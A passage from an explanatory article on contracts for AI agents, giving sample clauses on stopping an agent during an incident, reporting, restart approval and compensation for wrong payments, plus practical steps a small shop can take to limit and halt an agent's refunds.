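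3. Until the incident ends, the Supplier shall keep a person with authority to stop the Agent available by phone, send an update every 30 minutes and preserve all relevant records. It shall pass the order to any subcontractor that controls part of the stop. It shall also warn the Customer of related incidents elsewhere.
4. The Supplier shall provide a list of affected actions within 24 hours and a report on the cause within ten working days. It shall help the Customer reverse those actions and answer regulators.
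5. The Supplier shall provide this help whatever the cause. It may charge the agreed hourly rate if its report shows that the Customer's settings or data caused the incident.
6. Fees for suspended tasks stop when the Customer gives the order. They become payable if the report shows that the Customer caused the incident or that the Agent had no fault.
7. The Supplier shall fix any fault on its side before a restart. Only a person on the Customer's restart list may approve the restart.
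8. The Supplier shall compensate the Customer for wrong payments that the Agent makes after the deadline in paragraph 2, up to five times the annual fee. Other caps and exclusions in this contract do not reduce this amount.
9. The parties shall test the stop twice a year, at least once outside office hours, and record how long it takes.

A supplier will probably ask for an exception to paragraph 8 if the customer could have stopped the payments itself. The exception is reasonable if the customer had a working control and knew how to use it, but it would be unfair if the control had failed or the supplier had said the agent was already off.

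### What a small customer can do instead

A shop that pays $50 a month for an agent will rarely get any of these clauses. Clifford Chance accepts that customers may be unable to negotiate the terms of off-the-shelf tools. It suggests that customers with weak contracts limit what the agent may do and require a person to review important decisions.

The shop can choose a supplier whose standard product includes a pause control that customers operate themselves. It should connect the agent to Stripe with a separate key that allows only refunds, so that it can cancel this key without interrupting sales, and set an hourly refund limit outside the agent. These measures do not require the supplier's signature.

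Before buying, the shop can email the supplier and ask how to stop the agent at 2 a.m. on a Sunday, whom to phone and how long the stop takes. The answer may not be binding, because many contracts exclude promises made outside the written agreement, so the shop can ask the supplier to attach it to the order form. A vague reply is a good reason to choose another supplier.

A smaller supplier may be more willing to negotiate. Lander & Rogers says customers often have more leverage with developers that build or adapt tools on another company's AI. One of these developers might agree to answer the phone at night and stop its own agent, even if it cannot change the model provider's terms. If the shop can win only one concession, it should ask for a phone number that is answered at night, and test it before the agent handles any refunds.
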